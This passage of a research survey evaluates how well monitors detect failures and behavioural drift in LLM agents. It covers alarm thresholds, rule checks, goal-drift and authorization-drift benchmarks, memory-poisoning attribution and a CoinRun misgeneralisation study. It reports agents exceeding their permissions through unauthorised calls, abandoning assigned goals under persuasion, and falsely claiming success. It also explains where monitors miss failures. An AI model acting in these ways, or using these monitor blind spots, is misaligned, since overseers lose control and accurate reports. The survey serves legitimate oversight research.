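Planted errors can also carry traces of how researchers made them. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted faults in real runs and tested whether a rule that looked only for side effects of the planting could find them. The rule found every fault in one of their two collections. They could not rule out similar traces in the other, so they treat neither collection as evidence of how well detectors work. Dubey reports no comparable test. Zhao and colleagues also compared detectors on progressively longer prefixes of runs with natural outcomes. Average AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 for 376 software-repair runs and from 0.54 to 0.65 for 660 customer-service runs.

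### Good rankings, useless alarms

Dubey's most sobering result comes from a collection called AFTraj-2K. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built it in *AgentForesight* from 2,272 runs by teams of GPT-5.4-mini agents on mathematics, programming and open-ended questions. They planted over half of the 1,114 failures. For the failures that occurred naturally, they had GPT-5.4 find the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

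Dubey used the 1,882 runs with at least four steps. His monitor had an AUROC of 0.745, but at a threshold meant to interrupt 5 per cent of healthy runs, it caught only 4.8 per cent of failures. If it did interrupt healthy runs at the intended rate, it was no more likely to interrupt a failing run than a healthy one.

The two results are compatible because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a monitor uses one. Suppose 94 of 100 normal runs score below 1, the other six, which are awkward but correct, score above 10, and every failing run scores 5. Each failing run then scores higher than 94 per cent of normal runs, so the AUROC is 0.94. But to keep false alarms to 5 per cent, the threshold must be above 10, where the monitor catches no failures.

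Timing explains much of the result on AFTraj-2K. In 61 per cent of the failures, the run ended within three steps of onset, and neither the echo-state network nor the Mahalanobis distance caught any of these. In only 53 failures, or 7 per cent, did the run continue for nine steps or more after onset. The network caught 51 per cent of those and the distance caught 17 per cent, so this small group accounts for about 27 of the network's 37 successful alarms.

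On ATBench, another external collection, the AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.779, but the monitor caught 31 per cent of unsafe runs. AUROC was therefore a poor guide to the share of unsafe runs caught. The monitor caught about half of the unsafe runs in which the agent used excessive privileges and 4 per cent of those with inaccurate information.

According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), *PrefixGuard* (2026) showed the same gap between ranking and alarms on four sets of agent tasks. The PrefixGuard monitor learns from finished runs labelled as successes or failures, so the gap is not limited to one-class detectors.

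Alarms are even less useful because failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif's detector had an AUROC of 0.787 on customer-service runs. If it interrupts 10 per cent of successful runs, one alarm in four is correct when 5 per cent of runs fail, and about one in 17 when 1 per cent fail. These figures imply that it catches roughly 63 per cent of failures. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) tested established safety monitors and found that 39 to 58 per cent of their alarms were for safe runs.

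A detector can also raise its AUROC by measuring something trivial. Counting steps gave Naagarajan and Streif an AUROC of 0.716, because failing runs in their data tended to be longer. When they removed the effect of text length from their detector's scores, its AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679. Dubey's comparisons include no step count, although his planted loops may lengthen runs, which would give a running sum more chances to reach a high value.

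Zhang and colleagues obtained much better alarms on AFTraj-2K by training a seven-billion-parameter language model to judge every prefix. The model raised false alarms on 2.4 per cent of healthy runs and identified the exact decisive step in 59.5 per cent of failures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training, identified that step in 54 per cent of failures but raised false alarms on 43 per cent of healthy runs. The trained model had an advantage because it learned from runs that the researchers had made and labelled in the same way as the test runs. The researchers had also excluded any healthy run with a tool error, so the model's false-alarm rate could be higher in an ordinary office.

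### Is the detector reading the clock?

Mittag and colleagues examined ranking and timing more closely in OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026. All their lunar-lander runs used a single trained policy, so the results concern detectors more than office agents. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps, then tested them on 20 runs for each of nine anomalies, which began at step 166. They added five of the anomalies to the observations after recording the runs. The other four, such as a stuck engine control, occurred during the flight, so the policy had to respond to them.

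A common way to compute AUROC is to compare scores after onset with scores before it. This can mislead because a lander's situation changes during every flight. To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues took fault-free runs and labelled everything after step 166 as anomalous. A useful detector should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on these runs, because nothing has gone wrong. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, scored 0.81, and five others scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

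The researchers therefore compared each score after onset with the score at the same step of a fault-free run from the same starting conditions (a matched-time negative). The divergence detector's average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54, because it had mostly been measuring how late it was in the run. The average AUROC of PEDM, which scores the error in predicting the next state, fell only from 0.94 to 0.87.

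Although PEDM had the best average AUROC, it took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. A detector based on statistics of a sliding window ranked slightly worse, at 0.84, but took only 49. The difference was largest for some of the harder anomalies:

| Anomaly | PEDM: AUROC and steps to alarm | Fastest detector: AUROC and steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Every movement becomes larger | 0.93, 297 steps | Window statistics: 0.90, 27 steps |
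| Movements gradually become larger | 0.87, 326 steps | Window statistics: 0.80, 81 steps |
| Movements become larger only when the main engine fires | 0.64, 334 steps | CUSUM: 0.47, 146 steps |
| Observations arrive late | 0.70, 323 steps | Window statistics: 0.53, 73 steps |

PEDM's delay of 334 steps in the third test means it never raised an alarm, because missed anomalies are counted as 334 steps. Mittag and colleagues attribute PEDM's delays to its threshold, which they set at the highest score in held-out normal data. Most other detectors used a high percentile instead, so the delays were not measured at equal false-alarm rates. A lower threshold would make PEDM faster, but it would also raise more false alarms. To flag 95 per cent of the abnormal steps during gradual drift, PEDM would also have to flag 49 per cent of the normal ones.

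A detector can also have a short delay by chance. In the last two rows, the fastest detectors ranked abnormal steps about as well as random guessing would, so many of their alarms may have been false alarms that happened to come after onset. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a study of alarms within single language-model responses, corrects for this by comparing detectors with alarms placed at random positions. A detector gets credit for early warning only if it does better than the random alarms.

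### Checks that need no baseline

Dubey's most reliable results come from ordinary programs that test specific facts about a run. One recomputes the agent's stated total from its tool results, another checks that the agent made every required call, and a third checks that each tool result has a form the tool can return. None of these programs needs normal runs or a threshold.

On 120 Qwen runs at the usual low temperature, the first check caught 60 per cent of failures, and adding the check for required calls raised this to 96 per cent. Neither check raised a false alarm on the 63 successful runs. The novelty monitor caught 54 per cent of failures and interrupted 11 of the successful runs. Dubey had written the checks after studying these failures, so he tested them unchanged on 120 new runs. They caught 93 per cent of failures, with no false alarms on 64 successful runs. Without any adjustment,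 they also caught all 110 failures in a set of Llama runs, but that set had only ten successful runs on which to test for false alarms. Although the checks raised no false alarms on the 127 successful Qwen runs, their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent.

The third check raised no alarms on 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46 per cent of the corruptions planted in the agent's information, nearly always within one step.

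These checks catch only errors that someone has anticipated. The invoice agent that changes an account number, pays, and then restores the old number would pass all three, because the sums agree, every required call is present, and each result has the normal format. Novelty detection remains useful for such cases, even though it needs a baseline and raises more false alarms.

A more flexible option is to ask another language model to judge each step. Dubey assumed in his simulations that such a judge would catch 90 per cent of problems, but when he tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, it caught 55 per cent. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18 per cent of corrupted information. The monitor caught every case of corrupted information in the same dataset, so using both would cover more kinds of failure than using either alone.

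### Going back and trying again

Dubey also tested whether detecting an error can lead to a repair. When a check found an error, he returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts and let it continue. He did this for 55 failed runs, with three repeats, and varied what he told the agent. One version gave the agent no new information, because a second attempt can succeed by luck.

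| What the agent received before its second attempt | Failed runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The details of the error, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| An adaptive choice of response | 21% |

After correction for five comparisons, naming the failed check was the only method that was clearly better than a plain retry. Dubey did not test whether it was better than the general instruction, so the difference between 45 and 36 per cent may be due to chance. Across all 120 runs, naming the check raised the success rate from 52 to 73 per cent and used about one extra model call per run. It did not turn any correct runs into failures, because the checks had not flagged any correct runs.

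Alarms from the checks triggered these repairs. In a separate set of 25 runs, Dubey used the novelty monitor to trigger them instead, and retrying fixed only goal drift, in four of five cases. When a tool was broken, the agent got the same bad result again. Retrying didn't fix loops, but the alarm stopped the run after 10 steps instead of 30. Retrying also can't undo actions such as bank transfers.

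### Missing tests on stronger agents

A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no independent replication of Dubey's study on any agents, including those built on frontier models. Dubey ran the AFTraj-2K test himself, though on another group's data, and GPT-5.4-mini is the small version of GPT-5.4. Naagarajan and Streif also found that recalibration is needed, but they tested a different detector on open models.

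Studies suggest that stronger agents may fail differently. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs on customer-service tasks. The share in which the agent still claimed success ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for the Qwen3-Max-Thinking preview, with two Anthropic models at around 30 to 35 per cent. A surprise-based monitor may have little to detect when a run ends with an ordinary confirmation. *MAADBench* (2026), which includes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, found that early misreadings often led to faulty reasoning, tool calls and updates later in the run. If stronger agents take on longer tasks, more steps may remain after such a misreading, which is when Dubey's monitor did best. But no one has tested whether it would still work when the agent's later steps are fluent and plausible.

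## How can slow changes in an agent's behaviour be measured?

Behavioural drift is a gradual change in how an agent acts, either within a run or across runs. Suppose the invoice agent processes 200 invoices in one run. If it checks nearly every delivery note at the start but only half of them by the end, it has drifted within the run. If its behaviour is consistent within each run, but runs in June include fewer checks than runs in March, it has drifted across runs. To detect drift within a run, a monitor has only one sequence of dependent steps to work with, and it usually has to produce a result before the sequence ends. To detect drift across runs, an operator can average hundreds of runs and take time to investigate.

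Dubey found that monitors that score how surprising each step is on its own tend to miss slow drift. Measuring drift means comparing longer stretches of behaviour with a reference, and choosing that reference is much of the difficulty.

### What makes an agent drift

Within a run, the usual suspected cause of slow changes is the context, which is the text the language model reads before each step. It grows with every tool result and includes the agent's own earlier output. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) measured the effect of that output using 48 maths problems that a user reveals piece by piece. The model saw either the user's messages and its own earlier replies, or only the user's messages. Including the replies reduced the share of problems solved from 90 to 69 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 35 to 6 per cent for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout also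 did worse, but the difference could be due to chance.

When the context becomes too long, many systems compact it by replacing older parts with a summary. The summary may omit a standing rule, such as "never pay without a delivery note". *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) points out that a system can lose information this way without any component reporting an error.

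Other causes act across runs. The table gives the pattern one would expect from each cause, although several can act at once.

| Cause | Expected pattern | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Growing context | Behaviour changes with the number of steps, and a fresh session starts normally | Compare early and late steps on similar invoices |
| Compacted context | Behaviour changes just after a summary replaces older text | Look for the standing rules in the summary |
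| Stored memory | The change carries over into new sessions | Repeat a task with the memory switched off |
| Changed tools | Calls to one tool change from a certain date | Send the tool an old request and compare the replies |
| Updated model | Many measures change on the same date | Rerun a fixed set of test tasks |
| Changed users | Requests change, but the agent handles the old kind as before | Rerun the same test tasks and find no difference |

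### What to measure

The simplest measure is how often the agent calls each tool. Suppose 30 per cent of the invoice agent's baseline calls are searches, 50 per cent are look-ups and 20 per cent are payments. This week it made 200 calls: 80 searches, 80 look-ups and 40 payments. At the baseline rates, the numbers would have been 60, 100 and 40. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected number:

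χ² = 20²/60 + 20²/100 + 0²/40 = 10.7

If calls were independent, this statistic would exceed 6.0 by chance in only 5 per cent of weeks. But calls in the same run are related, so a threshold based on past normal weeks is safer.

Tool frequencies don't capture the sequence of an agent's actions. An agent that used to look up the purchase order, draft the payment and submit it may start looking up the purchase order only after submitting the payment. Its tool frequencies stay the same, but edit distance can detect the change because it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Here the distance is 2, because turning the old sequence into the new one takes one deletion (the look-up at the start) and one insertion (the look-up at the end).

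An agent can also call the same tools in the same order with different arguments. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the current share p of each argument value with its baseline share q:

D = Σ p log₂(p/q)

If the agent used to make 10 per cent of payments from the euro account and now makes 30 per cent, the divergence is 0.22 bits. The divergence becomes infinite if the agent uses an account that never appears in the baseline, so engineers usually add a small count to every option.

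An engineer can measure how far an agent has moved from its stated task by tracking the similarity between the embeddings of its recent steps and the embedding of the instruction. But by this measure, an agent that has to reset an expired password before it can pay an invoice will seem to have left its task. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* (2025) combines meaning with structure and timing in an Intent Drift Score, and reports a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings. The score cannot fall as a run gets longer, so an agent that strays and then returns to its task keeps a high score.

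Finally, a program can check whether the agent still obeys standing constraints, such as a ban on payments without a delivery note. Like Dubey's checks, this needs no baseline, but it covers only problems that someone has anticipated.

### A composite index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines twelve measures into an Agent Stability Index for systems in which several agents work together:

ASI = 0.30 C + 0.25 T + 0.25 I + 0.20 B

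C is the consistency of responses, T is tool use, I is coordination between agents, and B covers output length, new types of error and the rate of human intervention. Each letter stands for the average of three measures, rescaled so that 1 means perfect stability. The tool measures are the three described above: a chi-squared statistic for frequencies, edit distance for order and KL divergence for arguments. The first 20 interactions are the baseline. The index covers a rolling window of 50 interactions, and a value below 0.75 for three windows in a row counts as drift.

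Because of its weights, the index cannot detect some changes. If an agent's use of tools changes completely while every other measure stays at 1, T falls to 0 and the index is exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold. An operator who wants to detect changes in tool use should set a separate alarm for T.

All of Rath's evidence comes from 847 simulated workflows, so the reported fall in task success from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent reflects the simulation's assumptions about how such systems might behave. The comparison of human intervention rates is also partly circular. Rath reports 0.98 interventions per task for drifting systems and 0.31 for stable ones, but the intervention rate is part of the index used to classify them. The paper provides a useful list of things to measure, but it is not evidence that real agents drift at these rates or that the index would detect that drift.

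### Choosing the reference examples

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) shows how much a score can depend on what engineers compare behaviour with. Compass, an add-on for coding agents, compares each user prompt with two sets of short reference texts called anchors. Positive anchors describe good working habits, and negative ones describe mistakes the user has complained about. The score is the prompt's average similarity to the three closest positive anchors minus its average similarity to the three closest negative ones.

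Wang's original anchors were maxims, such as "simplicity over cleverness". On 100 synthetic prompts, half of them labelled as deviations, they gave an AUROC of 0.51, which is no better than chance. The maxims failed because they did not resemble anything a user would type, so their similarity to every prompt was low. Rewriting them as concrete first-person sentences, such as one about checking a deployment by loading the live web page, raised the AUROC to 0.79, and further changes to the design raised it to 0.92. A slower and more elaborate way of comparing the texts improved it by only 0.0008.

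Wang developed the anchors through repeated tests on the same 100 prompts, so the AUROC of 0.92 is probably optimistic. On separate prompts taken from real coding sessions and labelled by a language model, the AUROC was 0.83. Another limitation is that Compass scores the user's prompts, not the agent's actions. It may detect that a conversation is heading towards a familiar mistake, but it has nothing new to score while an agent works alone for an hour.

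### Fixed and rolling baselines

An agent's behaviour can be measured against a fixed baseline or a rolling one. A rolling baseline compares recent steps with the ones just before them, so it can barely detect slow drift.

Suppose a score rises by 0.02 standard deviations per step. This drift puts the average of the last ten steps 0.2 above the average of the previous ten, however long the agent has run. For independent steps, the difference between two averages of w steps has a standard deviation of √(2/w), which is 0.45 when w is 10, so random variation can easily hide the 0.2 gap. Measured against a fixed baseline from before the drift, the gap grows to 2.0 by step 100.

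| Comparison at step 100 | Expected gap | Random spread | Gap divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10 steps with the previous 10 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Last 50 steps with the previous 50 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Last 10 steps with a fixed, well-measured baseline | 1.9 | 0.32 | 6.0 |

A rolling baseline works much better with wider windows, because the gap grows with the window width w while the spread shrinks. But two windows of 50 steps can't be compared until step 100, and many runs are shorter than that.

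With a fixed baseline, legitimate adaptation also registers as drift. If the firm opens an office in Lisbon, Portuguese invoices may permanently raise the agent's scores by one standard deviation. A CUSUM with the settings used earlier (k = 0.5 and h = 4) would then raise an alarm about every eight steps until someone updated the baseline. A rolling baseline would adjust to the new invoices automatically, but it would adjust just as readily to harmful changes, such as the agent no longer checking delivery notes.

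Neither baseline shows whether a change is good or bad, so a person has to approve updates. In Compass, for example, users mark alerts as right or wrong, and prompts that caused false alarms become new positive anchors. The system accepts the new set only if it raises the AUROC on the test prompts by more than 0.005. This guards against careless updates, although the test prompts will also go out of date.

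A fixed baseline has to come from a period when the agent performs well, and a single run may not contain one. In a second study, Şenol gave three models 100-turn dialogues in which they had to track a changing budget, stock list or similar record. The models answered roughly 60 per cent of the questions correctly in turns 1 to 5, but about 10 per cent from turn 21 onwards. A monitor that treated the first 20 turns as normal, as Rath's index treats the first 20 interactions, would have included the drop in accuracy in its baseline.

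Hafez and colleagues propose a measure that does not require healthy examples. For any three consecutive messages, it estimates how much the second reduces uncertainty about the third when the first is already known. The measure fell by 87 to 92 per cent when they replaced messages with others from the same conversation, so it responds to broken connections between messages. But no single value is healthy for every system, so an operator would have to compare a system with its own past. The researchers have not tested the measure as a detector.

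### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents abandon an assigned goal. Each agent managed a simulated share portfolio, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Emails and news articles argued for the other goal, without ever ordering the agent to switch. The researchers compared each run with a baseline run by the same model without this pressure:

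drift through action = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks that suited its goal, in the baseline run (b) and the test run (e). If the shares are 80 and 60 per cent, the drift is 0.2. Negative drift counts as zero.

With an ordinary prompt, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to ignore the other objective completely, removed most of this drift.

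The agents had more trouble in another test, where they pursued profit temporarily and then had to return to cutting emissions. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and they drifted more after pursuing profit for longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, its only lapse was a slight failure to sell stocks it should have dropped.

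Such omissions were common, and across models, drift through inaction was larger than drift through action. Monitors that score each step can miss these omissions, because an agent that fails to sell produces no unusual step. Detecting them requires comparing the agent's behaviour with what an agent that had not drifted would have done by then.

To look for the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most drift scores fell sharply, so length alone did not explain the drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that models imitate the pattern of behaviour in their context, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

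Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had the models take over a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Some of the others recognised the right goal but did not fully return to it, and only GPT-5.1 was reliable across the portfolio experiments. How a model behaves in its own runs is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave when it inherits another agent's work. The effect of inherited context also depends on the task, as it was different in a simulated emergency department.

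Part of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently only after the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried on with the old goal. A monitor with a fixed baseline would have rated these agents as stable, although they were no longer doing what the prompt required.

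### Experiments on standing constraints

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance with an instruction instead of progress towards a goal. Coding agents completed twelve tasks in random order under one standing instruction, for example to reuse a cached login for speed. The code contained comments with arguments against the instruction, in this case about security. GPT-5 mini obeyed the instruction at first, but by the ninth task it disobeyed in all ten runs. It drifted little when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

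The tasks came in random order, so harder tasks at the end cannot explain the increase. But the agents had also read more hostile comments by then, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a long context from the effect of repeated persuasion. The results also depended on the counting method. In some runs without hostile comments, a text search found a growing number of violations, while a language model that counted only deliberate ones did not, so those agents may just have made mistakes.

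Agents also exceed their limits when nobody argues with them. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that an agent can complete within its permissions, each with a tempting shortcut that goes beyond them. An agent asked to draft an email, for instance, might search a manager's mailbox for extra detail. Across 25,207 runs with 13 models, the more capable models overstepped more often:

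| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with at least one unauthorised call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92% | 43% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 17% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 27% | 3% |

The lowest violation rates are partly due to agents that did little of the work. For 86 per cent of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analysed, at least one run succeeded without a violation, so most tasks could be completed without one.

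These figures do not show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. They describe the benchmark as a stress test. Much of what they call drift is not gradual. The most common violation was collecting too much data early in the run, and a single unauthorised call was enough to count as a violation. A check on each tool call would suit this problem better than a measure of slow change.

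### Does drift level off?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured drift as the KL divergence between a model's predictions for its next words and those of GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation and the original goal. They tested three open models in writing tasks with increasingly contradictory instructions and in conversations where the model played a customer. The divergence fluctuated around a stable level, which they take as evidence that drift is not a steady decline. Reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, although in some cases divergence rose again afterwards.

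To estimate the level, the researchers fitted a line to the change in divergence D from each turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise

If b is negative, high values tend to be followed by a fall, and the estimated equilibrium is −a/b. Dongre and colleagues interpret a negative b as a force that pulls the model back. But a score that drifts upwards for ever can also produce one. If D rises by c per turn, with independent noise of variance σ² around the trend, the expected slope is approximately

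b = −σ² / (σ² + c²v)

where v is the variance of the turn numbers. This is negative for every c. With a drift of 0.02 standard deviations per turn over ten turns, b is about −0.997, which looks like a very strong pull towards equilibrium. The reason is that a randomly high reading is usually followed by a lower one, whether or not the trend is rising.

The stable readings are better evidence, but the writing tasks lasted only eight turns, too few to reveal drift this slow. GPT-4.1 also receives the same conversation as the model it is compared with, so if the conversation misleads both in the same way, the divergence between them stays low.

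Behaviour can also stabilise at a poor level. The accuracy of Şenol's models also levelled off, at about 0.1. In dialogues where the questions never became harder, accuracy averaged between 0.10 and 0.14 over the last 80 turns. When the models received a correct summary of the current record instead of the conversation history, accuracy averaged between 0.82 and 0.86.

### Detectors that failed on new models

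Şenol also tested whether a monitor could have warned of a decline without knowing the right answers. The obvious signals were misleading. While GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, the similarity between repeated samples of its reasoning rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and the logical coherence of its replies fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model that has the wrong stock level in its context can reason from it coherently and reach the same wrong answer every time.

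To test the detectors more fairly, Şenol used the dialogues with correct summaries, where accuracy did not collapse by itself. In 18 dialogues per model, the questions became harder at scheduled points, and in 12 others the difficulty stayed constant. He developed detection rules on GPT-4o-mini, then applied them unchanged to two other models.

| Model | CUSUM on accuracy: changes detected | Coherence rule: alarms in dialogues with a change | Coherence rule: alarms in dialogues without one |
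|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 6 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

Both rules failed. CUSUM missed most changes even though it had access to the right answers, which a monitor in an office would not have. The coherence rule caught more but raised false alarms in half of Llama's stable dialogues and a quarter of Gemma's. The frozen CUSUM's design also prevented any alarm before turn 40, although the earliest changes came at turn 34. Şenol later removed this delay and also applied CUSUM to coherence, but it caught only 5 of 18 changes for Llama and 8 of 18 for Gemma.

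Part of the problem is that a single dialogue contains too little information. Suppose a model is normally right 80 per cent of the time, and a monitor averages its last 20 answers, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for a single check. Şenol calculates that accuracy must fall by about 24 percentage points for the monitor to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. Averaging the same turns across six dialogues reduces this to 10 points, and using 18 dialogues reduces it to 5. Repeated checks increase all three figures. In simulations of the actual detectors, a single dialogue was enough to detect only drops of about 50 points, whereas the scheduled changes caused drops of 10 to 30.

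This is a strong reason to look for small changes across many runs. When Şenol combined the dialogues in groups of six, CUSUM on accuracy detected all three types of scheduled change for both models. But he had only two stable groups per model to test for false alarms, and CUSUM raised a false alarm on one of Gemma's.

### Removing a suspected cause

These measures show that behaviour has changed, but not why. An operator who suspects a particular cause can remove it and see what the agent does. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to stored memories. It saves the state of a run just before an action and continues the run twice, once with all memories intact and once with a single memory neutralised. To neutralise a memory, a language model rewrites it to remove suspicious instructions while keeping its harmless facts.

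The comparison covers the next action and the final outcome. The action has changed if the agent picks a different tool, different arguments or a different order of calls. The outcome has improved if neutralising the memory prevents an attack or policy violation, or lets a failed task succeed. Pan and colleagues repeat each pair of runs three times and take the majority result, because an agent's behaviour can vary between runs.

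One of the invoice agent's memories might say that a supplier has moved to a new bank. If the agent pays the old account when that memory is neutralised, the memory caused the change. The test doesn't show whether the supplier really moved. It can also miss a cause if two memories contain the same false instruction, because neutralising one leaves the other in place.

Replaying a run for every memory at every step is too slow for live use and requires a copy of the environment where payments are not real. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the replay results to predict a memory's effect before the agent acts. Across three collections of poisoned memories and three agents, its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.94. Its predictions depended on the run's history as well as the memory. On one collection, AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.86 without the history, and to 0.79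 with the history in the wrong order.

Harmful memories were rare, so many alarms would still be false. In one test, 4 per cent of the memories caused drift, and the model flagged 55 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. This means that only about one in five flagged memories would be a real cause. Attackers' methods had also shaped the memories in these tests. An agent's own notes may cause subtler drift, and Pan and colleagues did not test the method on drift that arises without an attack.

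## Do novelty signals catch an agent that confidently pursues the wrong goal?

In goal misgeneralisation, the agent has had the wrong goal since training, so there is no drift to measure. But when conditions change, a novelty detector might flag the unfamiliar situation so that a person can step in before the agent acts on the wrong goal. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in the video game CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, and to their knowledge were the first to do so.

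### The coin experiment

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. The coin's placement follows the experiment by Langosco and colleagues. It is always at the far right, next to a wall, during training, but at a random place in the test levels, where the agent usually runs past it.

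Trinh and colleagues trained one such agent, the "weak agent". To stand in for a human supervisor, they also trained an expert on levels with randomly placed coins. They ran the weak agent on 1,000 test levels, and whenever the weak agent's uncertainty crossed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that step.

Five measures of uncertainty came from the agent's action distribution, the probabilities it assigns to its possible moves. The network first gives each action i a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

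pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Four of the measures were the highest probability, the highest logit, and the probability and logit of the action the agent had chosen. The agent asked for help when the measure was too low. The fifth was entropy, which is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here the agent asked for help when the value was too high.

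The researchers also tried Deep SVDD, a one-class detector. It trains a network φ to map normal observations into as small a sphere as possible, and its anomaly score is the distance from the centre c:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖

One version received the raw game image, and the other received the weak agent's latent representation of that image, meaning the output of its network's second-to-last layer.

Trinh and colleagues set each threshold at a percentile of the scores from training levels. They tried many thresholds and plotted the average reward, with no deduction for asking for help, against the share of steps on which the agent asked. One method is better than another if the agent earns more reward with it while asking on the same share of steps.

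### Help at the wrong moment

The weak agent earned more reward with every method than it did without help, even when requests were rare. The five action-based measures did about equally well. But with these measures, the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin.

The thresholds are further evidence that moving the coin barely changed the novelty signal. By definition, a threshold at the 20th percentile flags 20 per cent of steps in training levels. It also flagged very nearly 20 per cent in the test levels, and thresholds at other percentiles matched just as closely. A test step was therefore about as likely to trigger a request as a training step, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.5 for telling the two apart.

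Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent asks for help at the wall because it realises that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the agent to have any notion of a coin, is that it may be unsure because it had almost no practice at standing there with nothing to collect. In training, the level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside the wall.

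The researchers then added a control in which the agent asks for help with a fixed probability at every step. This random asking clearly beat the action-based measures and roughly equalled Deep SVDD. The latent version of Deep SVDD, which came closest to random asking, also spread its requests across the level, and the researchers found no correlation between those requests and a coin in the middle.

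Random asking works because some of the help comes early. Suppose the agent spends ten steps near the coin and asks on a random 20 per cent of steps. The chance that the expert acts at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent, though a single action may not be enough to collect the coin. An agent that asks only at the wall gets no help near the coin. Without random asking as a control, the uncertainty measures' improvement over no help would have looked like evidence that they had detected the problem.

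### What the agent's features leave out

To see whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies on the test levels to choose, at each step, whether the weak agent or the expert should act. An operator couldn't train such a policy in advance, because the new conditions are unknown until they occur, but the two policies show how much room there is for improvement. Both did far better than any other method. They also beat the expert playing alone, so the expert must have made mistakes that were avoided by switching to the weak agent at the right times.

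| Method | Information it used | When it asked for help | Compared with random asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five action-based measures | Action distribution | Mostly at the right-hand wall | Worse |
| Deep SVDD, latent version | Weak agent's features | Throughout the level, regardless of the coin | About equal |
| Policy trained on test levels | Raw image | On 11.4% of steps with the coin present and 0% without it | Much better |
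| Policy trained on test levels | Weak agent's features | On 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it | Much better |

The policy that used the weak agent's features asked for help near ledges. Coins in the test levels often lay on ledges, so asking there was a good strategy even for a policy that could not tell where the coin was. Trinh and colleagues infer that the weak agent's features do not represent the coin at all. In training, the coin's position gave the agent no information beyond what the wall already gave, so the agent could earn full reward without learning to recognise a coin.

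This evidence is indirect. A policy may ignore available information because ledges are easier to learn, and the researchers report no direct test, such as training a classifier to read the coin's position from the features. An earlier result suggests that "at all" may be too strong. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it less often, even when every training level had the coin at the end, so the coin must have had some influence on what they did, though these were different agents.

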